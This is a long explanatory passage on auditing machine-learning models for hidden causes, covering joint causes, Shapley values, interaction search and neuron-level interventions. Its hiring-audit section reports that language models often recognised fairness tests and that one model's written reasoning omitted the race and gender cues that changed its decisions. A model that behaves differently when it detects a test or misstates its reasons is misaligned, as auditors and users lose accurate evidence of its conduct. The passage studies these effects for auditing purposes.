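Testing in both directions solves both problems. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends this for studying the parts of a network: switching active parts off and inactive parts on. Adding either feature at (0,0) leads to a refusal under the OR rule, and removing either feature at (1,1) leads to an approval under the AND rule.

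It is easy to write a rule that defeats this as well. Suppose a system refuses an applicant if

(a AND b) OR (c AND d)

where a is membership of a racial group, b is a flagged postcode, c is renting and d is a recent change of job.

| Applicant | Change | Decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Has all four, refused | Remove any one | Refused |
| Has all four, refused | Remove a and b | Refused |
| Has all four, refused | Remove a and c | Approved |
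| Has none, approved | Add any one | Approved |
| Has none, approved | Add a and c | Approved |
| Has none, approved | Add a and b | Refused |

Changing race for the applicant who has all four features doesn't change the decision, because the system would also refuse her as a renter with a new job. Changing it for the applicant who has none makes no difference either, because race counts against people only in a flagged postcode. An auditor who ran only these two tests would find no evidence that the system uses race. Changing two features at a time can also show no effect, depending on the pair. Of the six possible pairs, four change the decision when the auditor removes them from the first applicant, and only the other two change it when the auditor adds them to the second.

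These are the only two of the 16 possible applicants whose decision stays the same whichever single feature is changed. If each feature were present in half of all applicants, independently of the others, changing race would change the decision for three applicants in eight. An auditor who tried this on a few dozen varied applicants would almost certainly notice that race matters. But this doesn't help the woman with all four features who wants to know why she was refused. Single changes also become less likely to reveal a feature's effect as a rule requires more features at once. If a system refused only people who had ten particular features together, then under the same assumptions changing any one of them would change the decision for only one applicant in 512.

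### Saturation

Something similar happens when a model adds up evidence but stops counting after a certain point. Take a model with the output

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

A network with a single ReLU unit can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which is the sum of the two inputs capped at 1. At (1,1) the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1. The gradient at (1,1) is also zero, meaning that small changes to either input don't affect the output. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are set to 0.

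This flattening is called saturation, and it occurs in real image classifiers. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan showed it in a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet. They gradually brightened 30 random photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the network's score for the class it had chosen for the original photograph. The score levelled off for every photograph, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The network's last step squeezes its scores into probabilities, but the scores before that step levelled off too, as did the activations in the middle of the network, so the squeezing was not the only cause.

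The network identified a camera in one of their photographs with a score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network can't have needed them to identify the camera. The researchers suspect that gradients flatten once a network has learned a feature well. If so, gradients are least informative about the features that most strongly support the network's prediction.

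Integrated Gradients addresses this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the path from (0,0) to (1,1) raises both inputs together. Each input has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output. These scores are more sensible than the 0 and 0 that come from removing one input at a time. But they depend on where the path starts, and the path also passes through off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness.

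### Changing the other features first

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more general solution, which is to check whether the outcome would depend on a feature if some other things were different. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. In the OR example, the missed payment is a cause of the refusal because the refusal would have depended on it if the postcode flag had been absent.

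This would be far too generous without some limits. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the definition in three parts, which for an audit come to roughly this:

1. The feature has the value in question and the model produces the output in question.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which changing the feature changes the output. If the feature keeps its original value under that setting, the output must stay as it was, even when any of the steps between the feature and the output go back to their original values.
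3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so Suzy's throwing and sneezing does not count as a cause of the shattering.

The second part distinguishes Suzy from Billy. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw. One of the steps between his throw and the bottle breaking is his rock hitting it, which never happened in reality. If that step is returned to its actual value, Billy throws, his rock misses and the bottle survives, so he fails the test. This works only if the description includes a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. If it includes only the two throws and the bottle, both children count as causes.

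Chockler and Halpern also measure how much each cause contributes. A feature's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the feature. A feature that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each voter gets 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter gets 1/6. In a vote of 1001–0, each gets 1/501.

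Each feature in the OR example gets 1/2, and so does each of the four features for the woman who had all four. The single-feature test scores each of them as if the system did not use it.

### Which changes should count?

A cause's degree of responsibility depends on which changes the auditor allows, and neither the definition nor the model decides this. The choice affects even Suzy's responsibility. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we may suppose that it would also have missed if Suzy hadn't thrown, nothing else has to change, and her responsibility is 1. If we rule this out because Billy has perfect aim, we have to suppose that he didn't throw, and her responsibility drops to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern mention a version of the definition with a list of allowable settings, which somebody has to write. The list is meant to exclude unreasonable suppositions, such as Billy missing despite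 his perfect aim.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a clearer example. One voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the first voter decides the election alone and the second is not a cause. If they can split their votes, the first voter could have split theirs 4–4, and the second voter's 3 votes would then have decided the election. This makes the second voter a cause with a responsibility of 1/2. Their responsibility would still be 1/2 if they had only one vote and the first voter had 1,000.

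The same thing happens in the earlier example of a lender that uses ten shopping habits in place of race, each of which lowers the score by 0.03. An applicant with all ten habits, an income of 1 and a repayment history of 0.6 scores 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, but needs 0.5 to get the loan. If only the habits may change, the auditor has to remove three before removing a fourth gets her the loan, so each habit has a responsibility of 1/4. If her repayment history may also change, raising it to 0.78 brings her score to 0.49, and removing any one habit then gets her the loan. Each habit now has a responsibility of 1/2, although the lender's formula is the same.

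An auditor could allow only combinations of feature values that occur in real applications. This is reasonable for a form with a few entries, where the auditor can check past applications for similar applicants. For a photograph, deciding which combinations are realistic is as hard as deciding what a face that differs only in gender should look like.

### Do joint causes leave traces?

Neural networks usually calculate a probability before giving a yes or a no, so this may seem to matter less for them. If a second sufficient reason makes a refusal even slightly more probable, the auditor can find it by reading the probability instead of the decision.

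In 2000, Lewis similarly suggested that a cause influences whether, when and how its effect happens. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered a little differently, whereas a small change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Critics replied that this counts too many things as causes. If rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, the rain influences the fire, but few people would say it caused the fire.

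Auditors have the same difficulty, because changing almost anything in a photograph moves the output a little. They need a cut-off for which changes count, and a joint cause can easily fall below it. Suppose a model adds up its evidence and converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The total starts at −4, and each of two features adds 8.

| Features present | Total | Probability of refusal |
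|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 12 | 0.99999 |

Removing one of the two features lowers the probability by 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.98. The smaller change is measurable, but StylEx, a system that searches for influential changes in medical images, would not count it because it excludes changes of 0.15 or less. The auditor would do better to measure the total before it is converted to a probability, since that total falls by 8 for each feature removed. This works here because the total is a plain sum, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that their network's scores also flattened out before the conversion.

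Mueller considers the same objection and replies that several causes with similar effects remain hard to find when researchers change only one at a time. Researchers also tend to turn a continuous measure back into a yes or no by keeping only the parts of a network whose effect exceeds some threshold. But he concedes that nobody had yet shown a case of full overdetermination inside a large language model, and that causes in a network usually add to each other's effects, so each one is visible by itself. I therefore expect that when the auditor can see the scores, joint causes will rarely produce a complete null result and will much more often lead to an underestimate.

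### Swapping names in a hiring prompt

Companies use language models to screen job applicants. In a name-swap audit of such a model, researchers submit the same résumé under names that suggest different races or genders and compare the answers. If the effect of a name depends on the rest of the prompt, finding no effect in one prompt is weak evidence that the name has no effect in another.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with the simple prompts used in earlier studies, along with instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no difference between the names. They then kept those instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for one open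 model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2% to 11%, in favour of Black candidates.

The results for three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depended on several parts of the prompt at once:

| Prompt | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes or no | Close to zero |
| Details about Meta, yes or no | 6–9% |
| Details about Meta, model explains its reasoning first | None measurable |
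| The same, but only the top 10% of candidates may pass | The gap returns |

An auditor who used the first or third prompt would have found no bias in any of the three models. The last row is a slightly unfair comparison because the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet there, after Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody under that instruction. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the talk of diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but when they deleted it, the gap stayed about the same size. So they knew that something in the company details mattered, but they couldn't tell what it was.

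The models' explanations didn't help either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed when the suggested race or gender was changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

An effect that depends on another feature in this way is an interaction. Its size is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) give figures that make this easy to calculate. They asked six small open models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They stated the candidate's race outright and wrote two versions of each of 20 job adverts, one that welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds and one that asked for things like a "seamless cultural fit".

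| Advert | Black candidate | White candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 8.45 | 7.16 | 1.29 |
| Exclusionary | 6.25 | 6.16 | 0.09 |

The interaction is 1.29 − 0.09 = 1.20 points. An auditor who switched the candidate's race using only the exclusionary adverts would have found almost no effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the result a penalty for non-white candidates, because their scores fell further when the advert changed. That seems misleading to me, since the Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates all scored at least as well as the white ones with either type of advert. Their scores fell further because the inclusive adverts had raised them higher.

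Effects that vary from case to case can also cancel out in an average. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each, identical except for a typically Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, the largest being 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. But changing the name changed Llama's decision in 3,643 pairs, about 15%. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average because they went in opposite directions.

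Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race. The test compared only Black names with white ones, and a borderline application might also get a different answer under another white name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which covers nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models, distinguishes bias that consistently favours one group from instability that affects both groups alike. An applicant who loses an interview to instability has still lost it because of her name, but the average gap between the groups won't show this.

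The best evidence on the other side comes from Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When the models ranked job candidates, they ruled out even a small disadvantage for Black names. In lending and triage, their test was not sensitive enough to rule out a disadvantage of that size.

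Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually recognised an obvious audit. When four applications differed only in the name, or only in something irrelevant such as a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao, 2025) similarly found that prompts that look more like a test of gender bias produce different answers about gender. Otherwise identical applications are therefore an unusual context, and a name may have a different effect there than in ordinary use. To avoid this problem, Vohra and Ravikiran put the names on applications of varying quality, and the models then rarely mentioned a test.

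The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts as short as possible, and Karvonen and Marks also found very little with short prompts. The newer models may have lost the 2025 models' sensitivity to company details, or they may still have it. Testing this would require repeating the name swap with different combinations of details. Ten details that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of the prompt for every pair of names, so researchers usually test a sample of them and summarise the results with measures such as Shapley values and interaction scores.

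## Testing features in combination

An auditor who suspects that features work jointly can change several of them at once. Running the model on every combination of a set of features would reveal every effect those features have, alone or together, but there are usually far too many combinations to test.

A 224 by 224 pixel photograph divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the auditor can cover any combination of them. Suppose the model can process 1,000 images a second.

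| Patches covered at once | Number of groups | Time for one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 19,110 | 19 seconds |
| 3 | 1,235,780 | 21 minutes |
| 5 | 2,289,653,184 | 27 days |
| Any number | about 10⁵⁹ | more than 10⁴⁸ years |

Testing every pair takes little compute, and testing every triple is feasible for a few photographs. But someone also has to read the results. If the auditor averages over a sample of photographs and accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm for each pair, about 191 pairs will look important by chance even if none is.

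Pairs and triples may also be too small. The zebra classifier described earlier gave 0.7 points for stripes as long as at least half the animal was visible. The zebra fills 49 of the 196 patches, so the auditor has to cover 25 of those 49 before the points disappear. Someone who tested every pair and triple would still conclude that only the ear mattered, and there are about 10³¹ groups of 25 patches, far too many to test.

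### How two features combine

Write f(1,0) for the output when the first feature is present and the second is absent, and so on. The interaction defined in the previous section is then

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

XOR in the table is a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is present.

| Rule | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
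| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A positive interaction means that the features do more together than their separate effects would suggest, and a negative one often means that they overlap. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from a model that described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. The patches showing the dog and the ball had a positive interaction. Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions because they were partly redundant.

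The calculation needs only four runs of the model, but the result depends on the rest of the input. For the lender that refuses anyone with (a AND b) OR (c AND d), a and b behave like AND when c and d are both absent, and their interaction is 1. When c and d are both present, the lender refuses the applicant whatever a and b are, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. A pair test on race and postcode would therefore find nothing for the woman who has all four features, just as the single-feature test did.

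The auditor could average the interaction of a and b over all four backgrounds. With only c or only d present, it is again 1, so the average is 0.75. This equal-weight average is the Banzhaf interaction. It shows that race and postcode interact in this system, but it no longer describes this applicant's situation.

### Sharing out the credit

In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who took part. Researchers now use it to divide a model's output among its features. The calculation starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each addition. It repeats this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added.

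As a formula, for a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [f(T with i) − f(T)] / (n × C(n−1, t))

The sum runs over every group T that doesn't include i, t is the number of features in T, and C(n−1, t) is the number of such groups with t features.

Two features can be added in only two orders. Under AND, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each feature averages one half over the two orders. Under OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each again averages one half. Under XOR, the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so each averages zero.

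| Rule, both features present | Change in output when one feature is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | +1 | 0 |

One advantage is that the values add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none. Scores from removing one feature at a time may not, since they add up to 2 under AND and 0 under OR, although the output with both features present is 1 in each case. Sundararajan and colleagues called this a common pitfall of removing features, and offered scores that add up as a safeguard against giving features too much or too little credit.

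Averaging also reveals joint causes that single changes miss. For the applicant with all four features, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4, so race no longer scores zero. For the zebra, the auditor can cover each patch with probability 1/2 and repeat this for about two thousand random patterns. Covering any one of the 49 zebra patches then lowers the average score by about 0.08 or more, so the test detects the effect of the stripes.

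But averaging loses information about how the features combine. Suppose two applicants each have a flagged postcode and a missed payment. The first applied to a lender that refuses people with both, and the second to a lender that refuses people with either. Each feature gets a Shapley value of one half in both cases. The first applicant could get the loan by clearing up the missed payment, while the second would also have to move house. Neither can tell from the Shapley values whether they need to change one feature or both.

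XOR is a worse case, because the single-feature test works perfectly and the Shapley value fails. Changing either feature always flips the output, yet both features have a Shapley value of zero because their positive and negative effects cancel out. An auditor who took a zero to mean that the model doesn't use the feature would be wrong for every possible input.

Auditors were studying groups of inputs by 2016, when Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* introduced a family of measures of how strongly a system's inputs influence its outputs. Like the single-feature test, the measures rely on changing inputs, but they also cover the joint influence of sets of inputs.

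Calculating exact Shapley values this way requires one run of the network for every subset of features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) did this only for problems with up to 25 features, which have as many as 33,554,432 subsets. For larger problems, researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets. The best-known tools, called SHAP, typically replace absent features with a mask or with values from other examples, and most of the resulting inputs are off-distribution.

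### Attributions that do no better than guessing

A more basic objection is that people use these scores to answer a question the scores can't answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have.

A method is complete if its scores for an input x add up to the model's output f(x) minus its average output on a baseline. The baseline may be the training data or a single reference input, such as a black image. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Developers often cite both properties as reasons to trust a method.

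The user in the theorem wants to know how the output would change if one feature rose or fell slightly while the others stayed the same. For example, an applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would help her, or a hospital may ask whether changing a watermark's pixels would alter a diagnosis. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

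A small example shows why this can be hopeless. Suppose a loan score depends only on income, on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant's income is 0.8 and the baseline is an income of 0. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Score at income 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

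Any complete method has to give income a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in all three. But earning more would help her with model A, make no difference with model B and hurt her with model C.

The proof extends this to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, some model has both, because one can change the model's behaviour elsewhere until the score matches. The result requires a family of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can compute, and a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

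They state the result in terms of two error rates. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly keeps the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly switches to the second when that is true. Each is calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. A user who always gives the first answer gets 1 and 0, which also reaches it.

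Real networks may not be the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the attribution scores with the effects of actually varying the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

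The image result has limited relevance to auditing because its features were single pixels, and few auditors want to know about one pixel. The theorem also leaves out features with only a few possible values, such as a yes-or-no race flag. However, the AND and OR lenders show the same problem with yes-or-no features. Their Shapley values are identical, but removing one feature changes only one lender's decision. A Shapley value can still be correct as an average over groups of features, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if one thing about a particular applicant changed.

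Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of the eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing the values of a watermark's 10 pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the model is smooth enough that its output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs at random settings would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. One pixel would need only 5 runs, but the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features. Networks that faint speckle can fool don't meet the smoothness condition.

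### Searching for a few strong interactions

Testing every group of features takes many runs, but if only a few groups matter, an auditor may be able to find them with far fewer. Kang and colleagues built SPEX (Spectral Explainer) on this idea. It assumes that the output is sparse, meaning that a few interactions account for most of it, and that each interaction involves only a few features.

SPEX starts from the fact that any function of n features that are either present or absent is a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of features:

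f(m) = Σ (−1)^(number of features in group k that are present in m) × F(k)

Here m records which features are present, and F(k) is the strength of group k's term. Each term changes sign when a feature in its group is added or removed. Sparsity means that almost all F(k) are close to zero.

The search works roughly as follows:

1. The auditor runs the model on a planned set of masked inputs. The plan adds the terms together in batches, so that each batch contains the sum of many F(k).
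2. Because few terms are large, some batches contain only one that matters.
3. To identify it, the auditor switches selected features from present to absent, or the reverse, in every mask. The batch's value changes sign if an odd number of the switched features belong to the group, and otherwise stays the same. A series of such switches spells out the group's members.
4. The program subtracts the terms it has found and looks again at the remaining batches.

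Engineers use the same mathematics to recover messages sent over noisy lines. With it, the auditor can learn which features belong to the group without switching each one separately.

The number of runs is about C × 2ᵇ × t × log(n). Kang and colleagues used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, where t is roughly the size of the largest group they expected to find. With logarithms to base 2, this gives about 29,000 runs for n = 196 patches. That is more than testing every pair would take, but it covers groups of up to five patches, of which there are over two billion.

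To check the result, they use the terms they have found to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. The measure of faithfulness is

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared variation of the true output around its average)

On long film reviews and questions about long passages, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score. A faithfulness of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always predicting the average. SPEX handled inputs of up to about 1,000 features, whereas methods that list every interaction become impractical at around 20.

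*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how this can help with an audit. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got it wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two uses of the word "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the errors almost disappeared.

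This is good evidence because the final test used ordinary English words instead of masks. But replacing four words is a bigger change than replacing two, so the evidence would be more convincing with a control that replaced four other words to check whether these particular ones mattered.

A few tens of thousands of runs is still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number by about ten times by also assuming that if a group of features matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. The method runs the language model with random sets of features masked, then trains decision trees to predict the model's outputs. Decision trees are good at learning this sort of hierarchy, and the interactions can be calculated directly from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe a model's behaviour on one input.

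To check the assumption, the researchers ran SPEX on 20 examples from each of two tasks until R² passed 0.9, then removed one feature at a time from the strongest groups. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. For 196 features, the ProxySPEX experiments would correspond to about 3,000 to 12,000 runs. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a standard method that ignores interactions.

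Both assumptions can fail. XOR has a strong term for the pair and none for either feature alone, so it breaks the hierarchy. Its Shapley values are zero for the same reason, since Shapley values use only the terms for groups with an odd number of features. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy. A name that helped applicants in one context and hurt them equally in another could cause the same problem.

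A rule that needs many features at once breaks the sparsity assumption. An AND of two features has four terms, each of size 1/4, but an AND of ten has 1,024 terms, each of size 1/1,024, so none is large. Missing such a rule would barely lower R², because a random mask leaves all ten features in place only one time in 1,024. A search could therefore have an R² close to 1 and still miss the rule that led to a particular applicant's refusal.

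The tree-based approach finds the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model, so Thies and colleagues later added a correction based on how the trees and the model differ on the sampled inputs. Their method, ProxySHAP, generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets, with both few and many runs.

The correction can also make the results worse. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of size k. For triples of patches in the photograph, that means many more than 38,416 runs. Any method is also hard to check on large inputs. Beyond 25 features, they relied on models or artificial examples whose structure reveals the correct answer, and for CLIP, which compares images with text, they had no correct answer to check against.

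Another way to save runs is to pick the most important inputs first and look for interactions only among those. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) suggests this for studying how a language model's interactions change during training, where a general picture is often enough. This method is riskier for an audit, because the selection could drop two features that are each sufficient for a refusal.

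### Interactions whose members have no names

When the features are pieces of text, a reader can look at the ones that interact and judge whether the combination makes sense. Kang and colleagues searched 128 sentences from encyclopedia articles for the ones that a language model had combined to answer a question. The strongest group of three consisted of exactly the sentences that people had marked as necessary.

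In a photograph, the search might return patches 58, 59 and 131. The auditor can cover all three together and confirm that the output falls by more than the sum of their separate effects. But, as with single patches, the result doesn't show what in those pixels the model uses. The auditor also can't easily pool results across photographs, because patch 58 may show an eyebrow in one and a wall in another.

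If the patches contain a hair and part of a mole, a dermatologist may be able to suggest why the two might matter together, and the auditor can test the suggestion on other pictures. But Kang and colleagues warn that interpreting interactions by hand can be slow and that people should not read too much into them. Butler and colleagues say interactions are harder to understand than a single score for each feature.

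If the specialist sees nothing unusual in the patches, the auditor can report which pixels matter and by how much, but not whether they contain a sign of disease, a mark left by the camera or a proxy for the patient's race.

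## Changing one unit inside the network

An auditor with a copy of the network can run the test on its activations instead of its inputs. This seems better than editing thousands of pixels together, because an activation is a single number that the auditor can set to any value without changing the others at that layer.

Most recent work of this kind studies language models, which contain attention heads and ordinary units that researchers usually call neurons. Attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. Heads and neurons add their outputs to a running list of numbers for each word, which later layers take as input. A circuit is a group of heads or neurons that together produce some behaviour.

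### "The manager is" and "The managers are"

Ablation means switching off part of a network, such as a neuron, or fixing it at a neutral value to see what changes. The neutral value may be zero, the neuron's average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another chosen input. Mueller explains it with a model that should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Suppose an auditor suspects that one neuron carries the information that the subject is plural. With invented numbers, the test goes like this:

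1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the neuron's activation, which is 2.0.
2. Run it on "The manager". The activation is now 0.3, and the score for "are" is 3 points below the score for "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the 0.3 with 2.0 and let the later layers calculate as usual.
4. Compare the scores again. "Are" is now only 1.8 points below "is".

The patch moved the difference by 1.2 points, which is the neuron's indirect effect. If changing the word itself to "managers" puts "are" 3 points ahead, the difference has moved by 6 points in total, and the neuron accounts for a fifth of that.

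An auditor can run the single-feature test on a neuron instead of a race flag, and can make the change exactly. But the auditor still has to know what the neuron stands for, choose a value the network could produce, and hope that no other part of the network does the same job.

### Neurons that respond to several things

To find out what a neuron stands for, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most, but these often have nothing obvious in common. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that single neurons often carry information about several concepts. This is called superposition, where features overlap because the network has more features than neurons. Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition.

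Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose that each of three features, when present, adds these amounts to the two activations:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the number in that feature's row, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. When only B is present, the reading for B is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while A and C each total −0.5, which becomes zero. The network can therefore distinguish three features with two neurons, but only if the features rarely occur together, because when A and B are both present, each reads as only 0.5.

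Now suppose the auditor sets the first neuron to zero. A falls to zero, and B and C each fall to 0.75. Changing this one neuron changes three features, so no single feature name describes it.

Even when a neuron has a recognisable meaning, the network may not depend on it much. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues tested this in *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) with four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each class of image, such as bookcases, they measured how much more strongly each unit responded to that class than to others (its selectivity) and how strongly it responded to images in general. They used these two measures to divide each layer's units into 16 equal groups. For each group, they trained a small classifier to predict the class from the group's activations, then set those activations to zero in the network and recorded how many places the correct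 class fell in its ranking.

The units that best predicted a class were the most selective ones, including those that responded more to other classes than to that class. Yet removing the units that favoured other classes did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. Removing units that were both highly selective and highly active caused the biggest falls. In AlexNet, removing one such group pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while no group moved "junco", a type of bird, by more than 60. The pattern was weaker in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, where other groups mattered too. The method may explain part of the pattern, because setting a unit to zero is a larger change when the unit is very active.

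Earlier results were just as mixed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which removing a selective unit made the network worse at recognising particular classes, though not always the class the unit favoured. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than confusing ones, whereas Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage.

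The interpretability company Goodfire, however, argues that many single neurons already make sense, in an essay discussed in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). In Goodfire's example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

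### Sparse autoencoders

The main attempt to get units that people can name is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to describe a layer's activations with a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry in the list is a latent. For activations a, the autoencoder calculates

z = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Dz + c

where z is the list of latents and â is a reconstruction of the original activations. W, b, D and c are numbers that it learns. Each column of D is the direction in which one latent moves the activations, and training keeps these columns at a fixed length. Training then makes the following total as small as possible:

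‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises long descriptions, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. Researchers then try to name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with three latents could recover A, B and C separately. An auditor could then remove A without changing B or C. Mueller also points out that setting a latent to zero is easier to justify than setting a neuron to zero, because zero is a latent's normal value but may not be a neuron's.

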